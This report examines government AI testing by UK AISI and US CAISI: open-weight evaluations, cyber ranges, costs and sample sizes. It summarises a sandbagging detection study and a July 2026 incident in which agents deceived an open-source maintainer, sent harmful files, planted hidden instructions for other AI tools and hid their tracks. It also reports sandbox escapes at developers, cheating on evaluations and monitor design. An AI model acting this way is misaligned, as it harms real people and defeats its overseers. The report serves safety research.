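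### How CAISI ran the models

The GLM-5.2 report describes the hosting in most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its "own cloud-based servers", using H200, B200 and B300 chips. It didn't send any questions to Z.ai's API, so the developer didn't receive its private tests.

CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) in one byte instead of two, because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. To check that compression or a faulty setup hadn't weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two sets of science and maths questions. This is a good check for short answers but less convincing for long agent tasks, where small errors have more chances to build up.

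Z.ai had also published a prompt for maths questions, and scores on those tests were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI could use the prompt only because Z.ai had chosen to share it.

### Criticisms of the comparisons

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the first report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. But CAISI's results don't always favour American companies. In 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, however, it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, a result it could have left out if it only wanted to promote American products.

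DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. CAISI attributes the disagreement with its own results to the choice of benchmarks. It says it committed to its set in advance, including two benchmarks that the models could not have trained on. Committing in advance makes cherry-picking less likely. Outsiders can download V4 Pro and repeat the public benchmarks, but they can't inspect PortBench to judge whether it is a fair test.

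The Decoder also disputes CAISI's view that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening, because an independent index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different tests, so both results could be correct. GLM-5.2 later trailed by about six months on CAISI's own measure, which is some evidence against a steadily widening gap.

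The safeguard comparisons mix the effects of model training and external filters. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models ran with their developers' external filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would on a customer's own server. This comparison is useful to a business choosing between an American service and a model it can host itself, but it doesn't show which developer did better at training the model itself to refuse.

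### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined how long defenders have before the hacking abilities of the best closed models become available to anyone, without safeguards. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

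AISI also ran longer attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on a different set of hacking tasks, so the four-month figure for hacking is fairly well supported.

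UK AISI warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities.

### What holding the weights permits

Testers who have a model's weights can train it further, to improve it at a type of task it handles badly or to remove its tendency to refuse. Attackers can do the same, so a test of the model as released may miss what it can do after they modify it. CAISI acknowledges this in its GLM-5.2 report and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, but it did not test any version with the trained-in refusals removed. Neither institute's published comparison made much use of the extra methods that the weights allow.

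Testers can also read the model's activations and repeat a test as often as their chips allow, with no rate limit. For example, V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

An open-weight model also stays fixed. No company can update or withdraw it halfway through a test, and researchers can return to it years later with better methods. The same weights can still get different scores. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored about 21% in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. The difference must come from chance or from how the testers ran or scored the test.

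Governments gain these advantages only once the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, which published their results on 23 July, ran only a selection of hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. K3 scored 32% but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

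A government that wants results before an open-weight release therefore still needs access to someone else's copy. If it waits until the weights are public, it can run any test it likes, but nobody can recall the model if the results are bad.

### A test of whether evaluators can catch a model that underperforms

Even a tester with the weights may not notice that a model is sandbagging (deliberately hiding what it can do). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to test how well evaluators could detect it. Most of the researchers worked at AISI, and the others at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

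A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. It made both from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, and trained them to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a hidden password. The red team used the password to confirm that the abilities were still there. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and the other, Oak, only on hacking tasks. To cause false alarms, the red team also gave Oak and two of the models that weren't sandbaggers odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

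A blue team of the same size played the evaluator. It got the weights of all five models and their scores on various tests, but no information about how the red team had trained them. It wasn't allowed to work out which original models the five came from. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and could examine activations but not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

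The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It caught Oak, but it suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase it classified two correctly, catching Cedar and clearing one honest model, but it reversed its correct judgment of Oak. The table includes some results from checks the researchers made after the game.

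| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but raised false alarms about honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Black-box | Some honest models improved as much as the sandbaggers, or more |
| Deception probes | Activations | Pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but failed on Oak |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Training access | Restored both sandbaggers' abilities, but also improved some honest models |
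| Training on a different task | Training access | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Training access | Improved none of the models |

A deception probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. The blue team trained its probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how the activations differed. The probes were probably the best method of the first phase, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

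The blue team's most successful method was to train the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task. This raised Cedar's scores sharply. The team ran out of time to try it on hacking tasks, where it would probably have caught Oak. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the size of the increase was a poor measure of Oak's hidden ability. One model with no hidden ability gained 10 points on a science test, enough for the blue team to continue suspecting it.

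Removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on a correct example before testing it, without determining whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now. A developer could offer the same training through an API, but the developer could then see the example and learn what the test involved.

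The method also needs a correct example, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A model that sandbags to serve its own goals might resist the training better than one that a password unlocks. The study used ten models, five of them simpler ones in a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to give a general failure rate. The red team also built underperformance into its models, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing, where a tester might have noticed. This is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to what would happen by accident in training.

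In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The sandbagging study supports the general concern, because its red team hid abilities from skilled testers who had the weights, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so.

### The hardware a tester needs

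The number of chips an institute needs depends mostly on whether it wants to run a model or train it. The following calculations assume chips with 141 GB of memory each.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each has 1.05 TB of weights, all of which must be in the chips' memory while the model runs. Eight chips hold 1.13 TB, which leaves less than 10 GB per chip for everything else, including the memory the model needs to keep track of the text it is working on. A long agent task produces a great deal of text, so in practice the institute needs about 16 chips, which would leave about 1.2 TB free.

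Further training of all the model's parameters takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter instead of one, because the chips have to hold the parameter, a more precise copy of it, its gradient, and two running averages that control the size of each change. The total is 16.8 TB, which takes about 120 chips to hold, not counting the activations that training also has to store.

Newer models need more. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

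| | Model with 1.05 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, at the same bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.05 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Chips to hold the weights alone | 8 | 20 |
| Full further training | 16.8 TB | 44.8 TB |
| Chips for that training, before activations | About 120 | About 320 |

An institute can train a model on much less hardware by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. If the adapter is 1% of the size of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model, training it takes about 170 GB of memory on top of the weights, so the 16 chips might be enough. This should suit a small job such as training on one example. Full training may still bring out more of the model's abilities when the tester wants to teach it a lot of new material.

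Storing each parameter in fewer bits also reduces the memory a model needs. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was released with a mixture of four-bit and eight-bit weights, and a four-bit weight takes half a byte. But the launch-day setups that SemiAnalysis recorded for older H200 chips did not use those original weights. An institute with older chips may have to test a slightly different version from the developer's, and should check that the scores still match, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

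### What remains unequal

A government can easily afford to buy sixteen chips, and it can rent 120 for a short training job. The developer already has far more because it trained the model from scratch. It can therefore try many elicitation methods at once, while a small institute has to choose a few. Long test runs widen this gap because each attempt occupies chips for hours.

Information about a model is harder to get than hardware. In the sandbagging study, both teams had the same weights, but only the red team knew the password and how it had trained the models. A developer has the same kind of advantage over a government, because the weights don't come with earlier versions of the model, the results of the company's own tests or a list of the training data. An institute testing a closed American model may get some of this from the developer, so it can know more about that model than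 about a Chinese model it has downloaded.

Testers' skill is also a limit. AISI, one of the best-equipped government testers, helped run a contest in which the evaluators had full access to the weights but got most of the answers wrong. More time would have helped, and open weights give testers more time because they can keep their copy indefinitely. But attackers can download the model on the same day and keep it indefinitely too.

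## The British cyber ranges and the cost of a fair test

Most of AISI's hacking tests are short tasks that each test one skill. An attack on a company takes many steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to combine them. To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles, then moved to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple, looked little like real networks and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

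The short tasks were also becoming too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, scored nearly 100% on the set AISI used to track progress, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range.

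A model's completion rate on a long chain of steps is very sensitive to how reliably it completes each step. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a model must get every one right. If it completes each step with probability p, it finishes the range with probability p^32. Raising p from 96.3% to 98.4% would then double the completion rate, from about 30% to about 60%.

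The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it was given access, but AISI couldn't tell from the test whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the equipment, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the equipment. A tester can partly avoid this problem by also starting some runs at a later stage of the attack.

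### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate parts (corporate, management and research), encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated computer for the administrator. A model starts without login details and must gain administrative control of the research part. AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which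 took this detail from another outlet's summary.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

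An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI gave the models a goal but no directions. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

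A range without a planted route is more realistic, but a failure on it is harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or the network had no way in. The two Astra models found a way in, so AISI can now treat GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as evidence about that model.

### How far the result carries over to real networks

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests, so the result shows what the models can do without them. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

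The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach internal servers directly from their starting machine, though they still had no login details. This put them in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. AISI's checks had missed the fault. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will strengthen the isolation and test models from both inside and outside the network.

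The network also had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly inside AISI's simulation, and the systems lacked the patches released since September. The network was small and kept everything on its own machines, while most companies now rely on cloud services.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models had no internet access and no human helper, and AISI thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. It therefore calls its findings a floor for what the models can do. That is fair for their general ability. But the success rates might have been lower without the router fault, so they aren't a floor for attacks that start outside the network.

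The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

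### Why a small token budget understates ability

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads a screen of output, plans its next move or corrects a mistake. If the agent reaches its token limit before it finishes, the tester records a failure, even if it was still making progress.

For The Last Ones, AISI plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. The models were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with a larger token budget.

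Retries probably explain much of this effect. Suppose a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time. With only one attempt at each step, it finishes about 3% of its runs. If it can retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it finishes about 72% of its runs, even though it is no more skilled. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake twice.

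A low token limit could have changed the Zero Energy results. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, its $50 run used roughly 22 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would probably have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes, and might have concluded that the range was still too hard for any model.

Limits of that size were normal until recently. AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens for each of its easier short tasks and up to 50 million for the harder ones. On The Last Ones, it ran some older models to only 10 million tokens.

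The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI later found that a higher limit changes both how capable the agents look and how fast frontier models seem to improve. If newer models make better use of long runs, a fixed low limit will hide some of their progress.

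More tokens don't always help, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will use them on more failed attempts. The best way to find out whether they help is to raise the limit until the score stops improving. A tester without the budget for that should at least publish the curve of performance against tokens along with the score, as AISI did in April, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

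A reasonable minimum budget for a government test is what a serious attacker would spend. At $168 per run, a criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, or a few much longer ones. A test that spends much less may miss attacks that an ordinary criminal gang could afford.

### How much ten or twelve runs can prove

Long runs are expensive and slow, so testers usually do only a few. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, a standard calculation, and 7% to 65% by a more cautious method.

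*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later build of the same model completed the range in six of ten attempts, up from three. AISI commented that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". This is plausible, but the completion rates are weak evidence for it. If both builds had a true success rate of 45%, ten runs of each would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each build to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

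Counting the steps completed in each run provides much more information than recording only a pass or a fail. For example, AISI gave Opus 4.5 only five runs with the full budget on The Last Ones, and none finished. Based on completions alone, the model's true success rate could be as high as 45%, because a model with that rate fails five times in a row about 5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 completed no more than about half of the steps on average, which makes a rate near 45% very unlikely.

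Twelve successes out of twelve are more conclusive. The lowest plausible success rate p is the one at which 12 straight successes would happen only 5% of the time:

p^12 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78

AISI can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy, router fault included, at least 78% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the figure is 76%. Another 12 successes by GPT-6.2 Astra would only raise its figure to 88%, so AISI would learn more by spending the money on a different test. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

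These calculations cover chance only. A thousand runs of Zero Energy would all have had the same router fault.

### Fitting the runs into the time available

Each of GPT-6 Astra's runs took almost two days. If an American agency received such a model for the full 30 days that the executive order allows, it could complete about 17 consecutive runs. Catching something a model does 5% of the time takes about 60 attempts (see the opening chapter), which would take three and a half months at that rate.

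Testers can avoid this by running many attempts at once. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. Given their median and fastest times, the 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total. Four days contain only 96 hours, so some runs overlapped. The dates also suggest that the hold on new models that the White House had requested in September did not keep AISI from testing this one early.

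To run attempts in parallel, the tester normally needs a separate copy of the range for each one, because two agents on the same network could interfere with each other. The developer also has to serve tokens fast enough. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used about 79,000 tokens a minute, so 12 at once would use about 950,000. If the developer limited the tester to 400,000 tokens a minute, only five could run at full speed.

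An agreement on testing time should therefore also specify a rate limit. Twenty working days with one run at a time may be less useful than four days with 12 runs at a time. Among the government testers, only the European AI Office has a clear legal right to insist on such a term.

Parallel runs don't shorten the work staff do to set up the model, fix faults, work out what happened in each run and check that each success is genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra used nearly 900 million tokens in total. Much of that was probably the model re-reading its own earlier work, but it is still far more than anyone could check by hand. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps people follow what an agent did and choose which parts to read closely.

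### What the tests cost

The tokens for the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $6,700 in total, if the average run cost about as much as the median one. That is less than 0.1% of CAISI's reported annual budget of $10 million, and a much smaller share of the £360 million in British government backing for AISI.

Another AISI project cost even less, using under £1,000 worth of tokens in total. Its engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to access other users' data, which AISI said cost under £150 in tokens to find.

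Building a range costs much more. If five specialists had worked full-time on Zero Energy for its five months, at $200,000 a year each, their time alone would have cost about $417,000, roughly 60 times as much as the tokens. The real team may have been larger or smaller, but staff time would still cost far more than tokens. That would be a modest expense for AISI but about 4% of a year's budget for CAISI, for a range that might last less than a year.

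The two institutes also differ in their hardware. When the British government launched AISI in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Full further training of Kimi K3, the most demanding job considered in the last chapter, would take less than a tenth of Isambard-AI's chip memory. CAISI has used rented cloud servers for the open-weight models it tests.

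But a supercomputer doesn't help much with a test like Zero Energy. OpenAI's models run on servers that OpenAI chooses, so AISI needs tokens from OpenAI, plus ordinary machines to simulate the network. AISI can use Isambard-AI to study open-weight models and develop new methods on them, but it would need a closed model's weights to run that model there.

Developers publish more about their test results than about what the tests cost, so their work is easier to compare than their spending. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a private set of 20 recently disclosed software flaws, because the model might have seen older ones in training. It also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a set of challenges built around real software and hardware. The success rate on the easiest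 challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. On the hard ones it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category.

Irregular's challenges come in several levels of difficulty, and no model has solved the highest level yet, so they can measure further progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models had sharply different results on Zero Energy, but if two later models both always succeed, the test can't show which is better at breaking in. It can still compare their speed and cost. AISI may be preparing harder tests, but on the published results, the tests on the developer's side could measure more further improvement.

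A developer also pays less for each test than an outsider, because it pays its own computing costs rather than the retail price. It can also run tests on spare chips between other jobs. The saving is too small to matter for a single range, but it would matter if a fair test needed runs of several billion tokens each, repeated for many agent designs. At $2.30 per million tokens, a hundred runs of five billion tokens would cost over $1.1 million. AISI could pay for that occasionally, but CAISI would have to give up a large part of its other work.

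### Who pays for the tokens

AISI's cost figures use OpenAI's public prices. The version of the model with its safeguards off was not sold publicly, so the figures are estimates of what the tokens were worth. They don't show whether AISI paid OpenAI for the tokens.

A developer could reasonably supply the tokens for free, because it benefits from the findings and charging a government to test a product for danger seems odd. The European code forbids outside evaluators from depending financially on the developer, but tokens that an evaluator can use only for the test are hardly income. AISI could also afford to buy them, so losing free credits would not hurt it much.

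The greater risk is that the company decides how many tokens to give. If it supplies 10 million per run, that is in effect the test's token limit, and it may determine the result. An evaluator with little money of its own can't buy enough extra tokens, and it may also hesitate to ask the company for more just after criticising it.

Paying the full price would solve that problem, but a company could still refuse access, which is the larger problem. It would be sensible for the institute to set the token budget before testing starts and pay for it at a published rate. If the developer provides the tokens free, the two sides could agree on a minimum in advance, and the institute could publish the amount with its results so that readers can see whether the tokens ran out before the model stopped improving.

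### Whether money, time, staff or hard tests are scarcest

Token costs are a minor problem for an institute at current prices. Time is a serious constraint when a developer allows only a few days for testing, but running tests in parallel eases it a great deal, and the developer can add days or raise the rate limit whenever it chooses.

Hard test environments are scarce. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy cyber range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute now has to build a harder range while developers release new models every few months. It also has to make its environments safe to use, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests for some weeks in 2026 until it had done so.

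This is largely a shortage of people. Designing a network that is realistic, well defended and still possible to break into takes rare skills. AISI found some of those skills outside the civil service. In a brochure from SpecterOps (2026), an American security company, AISI thanks the firm for its expertise "in designing and building the cyber ranges" used in AISI's research. AISI has also worked with Irregular, which tests models with OpenAI. Governments and developers therefore draw on some of the same specialists, and the developers can usually pay more.

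AISI's specialists can't test the next model while they are building a range, and they already have plenty of other work. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, in biology and chemistry as well as hacking.

AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 together, and sharing ranges would save them work, since a range that took one institute five months to build could serve both. But each extra user makes it more likely that details of the range will leak into a model's training data. The two institutes could reduce that risk by sharing a working copy without publishing the design.

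Models might also help to build the tests. A model that can find a weakness in AISI's research platform for £150 could look for shortcuts in a new range before anyone uses it, and might have found the router fault. It could also show that a range without a planted route can still be broken into. But for the hardest ranges, the only model good enough to do this might be the one that AISI is about to test.

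## The British testing incident of July 2026 and the rebuilt environment

The Astra models had no internet access when they broke into Zero Energy. Until a few months earlier, AISI had normally allowed internet access during its cyber tests because real attackers have it. In late July 2026, some of the agents it was testing used that access against real people.

AISI gave its own account a week later in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task.

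| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them, but this isn't very reassuring. Even if all five behaved alike, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

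In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to find. GPT-5.6 Sol did much less. CyberScoop reports that it reused another agent's access tokens to try to recover accounts and also tried an attack through a server, but that OpenAI found no sign the server attack had worked.

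AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought several cases came close to causing it. One member of the public was suspicious of the malicious code and so opened it only in an isolated environment.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed in its general monitoring that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The agents had been acting outside their task on and off since 25 July.

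### Why the internet was on, and what AISI had assumed

AISI wanted to measure the most a model could do in the hands of a capable attacker. Such an attacker can look things up and download tools, so AISI's agents needed to download tools too. AISI says this set-up was common practice in frontier testing, and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models.

AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Some of the warnings had come from its own work. In April, according to AISI, an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was. AISI also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which suggested that they might well cheat outside a test range if they had a way out. It published that finding on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned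 action.

The institute had also assumed that models trained to behave well would leave real people alone without being told to, so it gave them no such instruction. It had assumed that the task was fair too, but in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the intended task. That mistake doesn't fully explain the incident, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went after real targets.

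The sandbox worked as AISI had designed it. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But it did very little to protect anyone outside AISI from the agents.

AISI's later experiments suggest that a clear instruction might not have prevented the incident. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. In some cases it agreed that the attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway, and in others it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

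AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on. The finding is evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the model made an honest mistake about where it was. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the follow-up was itself an experiment, and a model that suspected this would have been right. The distinction hardly matters for designing a test environment, because the written warning failed to stop the attack in either case.

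### The developers' own failures

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents that summer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both without their safeguards, escaped from an isolated test at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, which held the test's answers. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, the go-between they used to fetch software packages, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

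Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and at first found three cases in which Claude had reached real systems. Anthropic says it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. In one case the model published a malicious software package, which real machines downloaded and ran.

Irregular ran into the same kind of error with an OpenAI model on 29 July, the day after AISI discovered its own incident. The made-up name of a simulated target happened to match a real website, which the model broke into. SC Media reports that Irregular, a contractor, traced disclosures by several of its customers to a single fault in one of its test scenarios.

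These failures had different causes. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier at the company, Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed a barrier was in place, and AISI had chosen not to have one. But an institute that had copied any of these companies' methods in July 2026 would not have been safe. Matching developers is a sensible goal for access, time and computing power, but institutes should judge containment by whether the agent can reach anyone outside, not by how well developers contain it.

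A government also has more to lose. If the agent's code had got into the open-source project, a British government institute would have been the source of an attack on users in many countries, including allies whose companies supply the institute with models.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and rebuilt its environment with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had completed a first phase of the work and could resume most of its testing. Anthropic announced about five weeks after the incident that it had resumed outside cyber tests, with hardened sandboxes, live monitoring and stricter terms for third parties, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

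AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. It had already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and in August it began building them into the cyber ranges. These controls can let an agent download a tool from one approved site while blocking everything else.

This is hard because a site like GitHub is both a good source of hacking tools and the place where the Mythos 5 agent put pressure on the maintainer. The tester has to allow downloads from the site but block posts to it. Such a filter can also be attacked, as OpenAI found with its package proxy. It is safer to copy the tools into the range beforehand and have no route out, but then the agent can use only the tools that somebody thought to include, and staff have to keep the collection up to date.

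AISI's new principle is that a sandbox should contain a model even if the model tries to escape. A single barrier is unreliable against models that can find unknown flaws. A second barrier helps if it runs on different software, so that one flaw doesn't open both, but it also slows set-up and causes more faults that look like failures by the model. AISI has warned that sandboxes could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

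**Live monitoring.** General security monitoring took up to three days to detect the July activity, so AISI committed to monitoring each run live, with the ability to flag or block an action as it happens. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical method, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network monitoring.

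The main drawback is that the monitor slows testing. If a 15-hour run contains 3,000 actions and the monitor takes two seconds to approve each one, the run takes 100 minutes longer. If the monitor blocks one harmless action in 1,000, it will interrupt the run three times, and a set of 12 runs will produce 36 interruptions for staff to sort out. The tester can make the monitor less strict or have it check only actions that leave the machine, but it will then miss more harmful actions.

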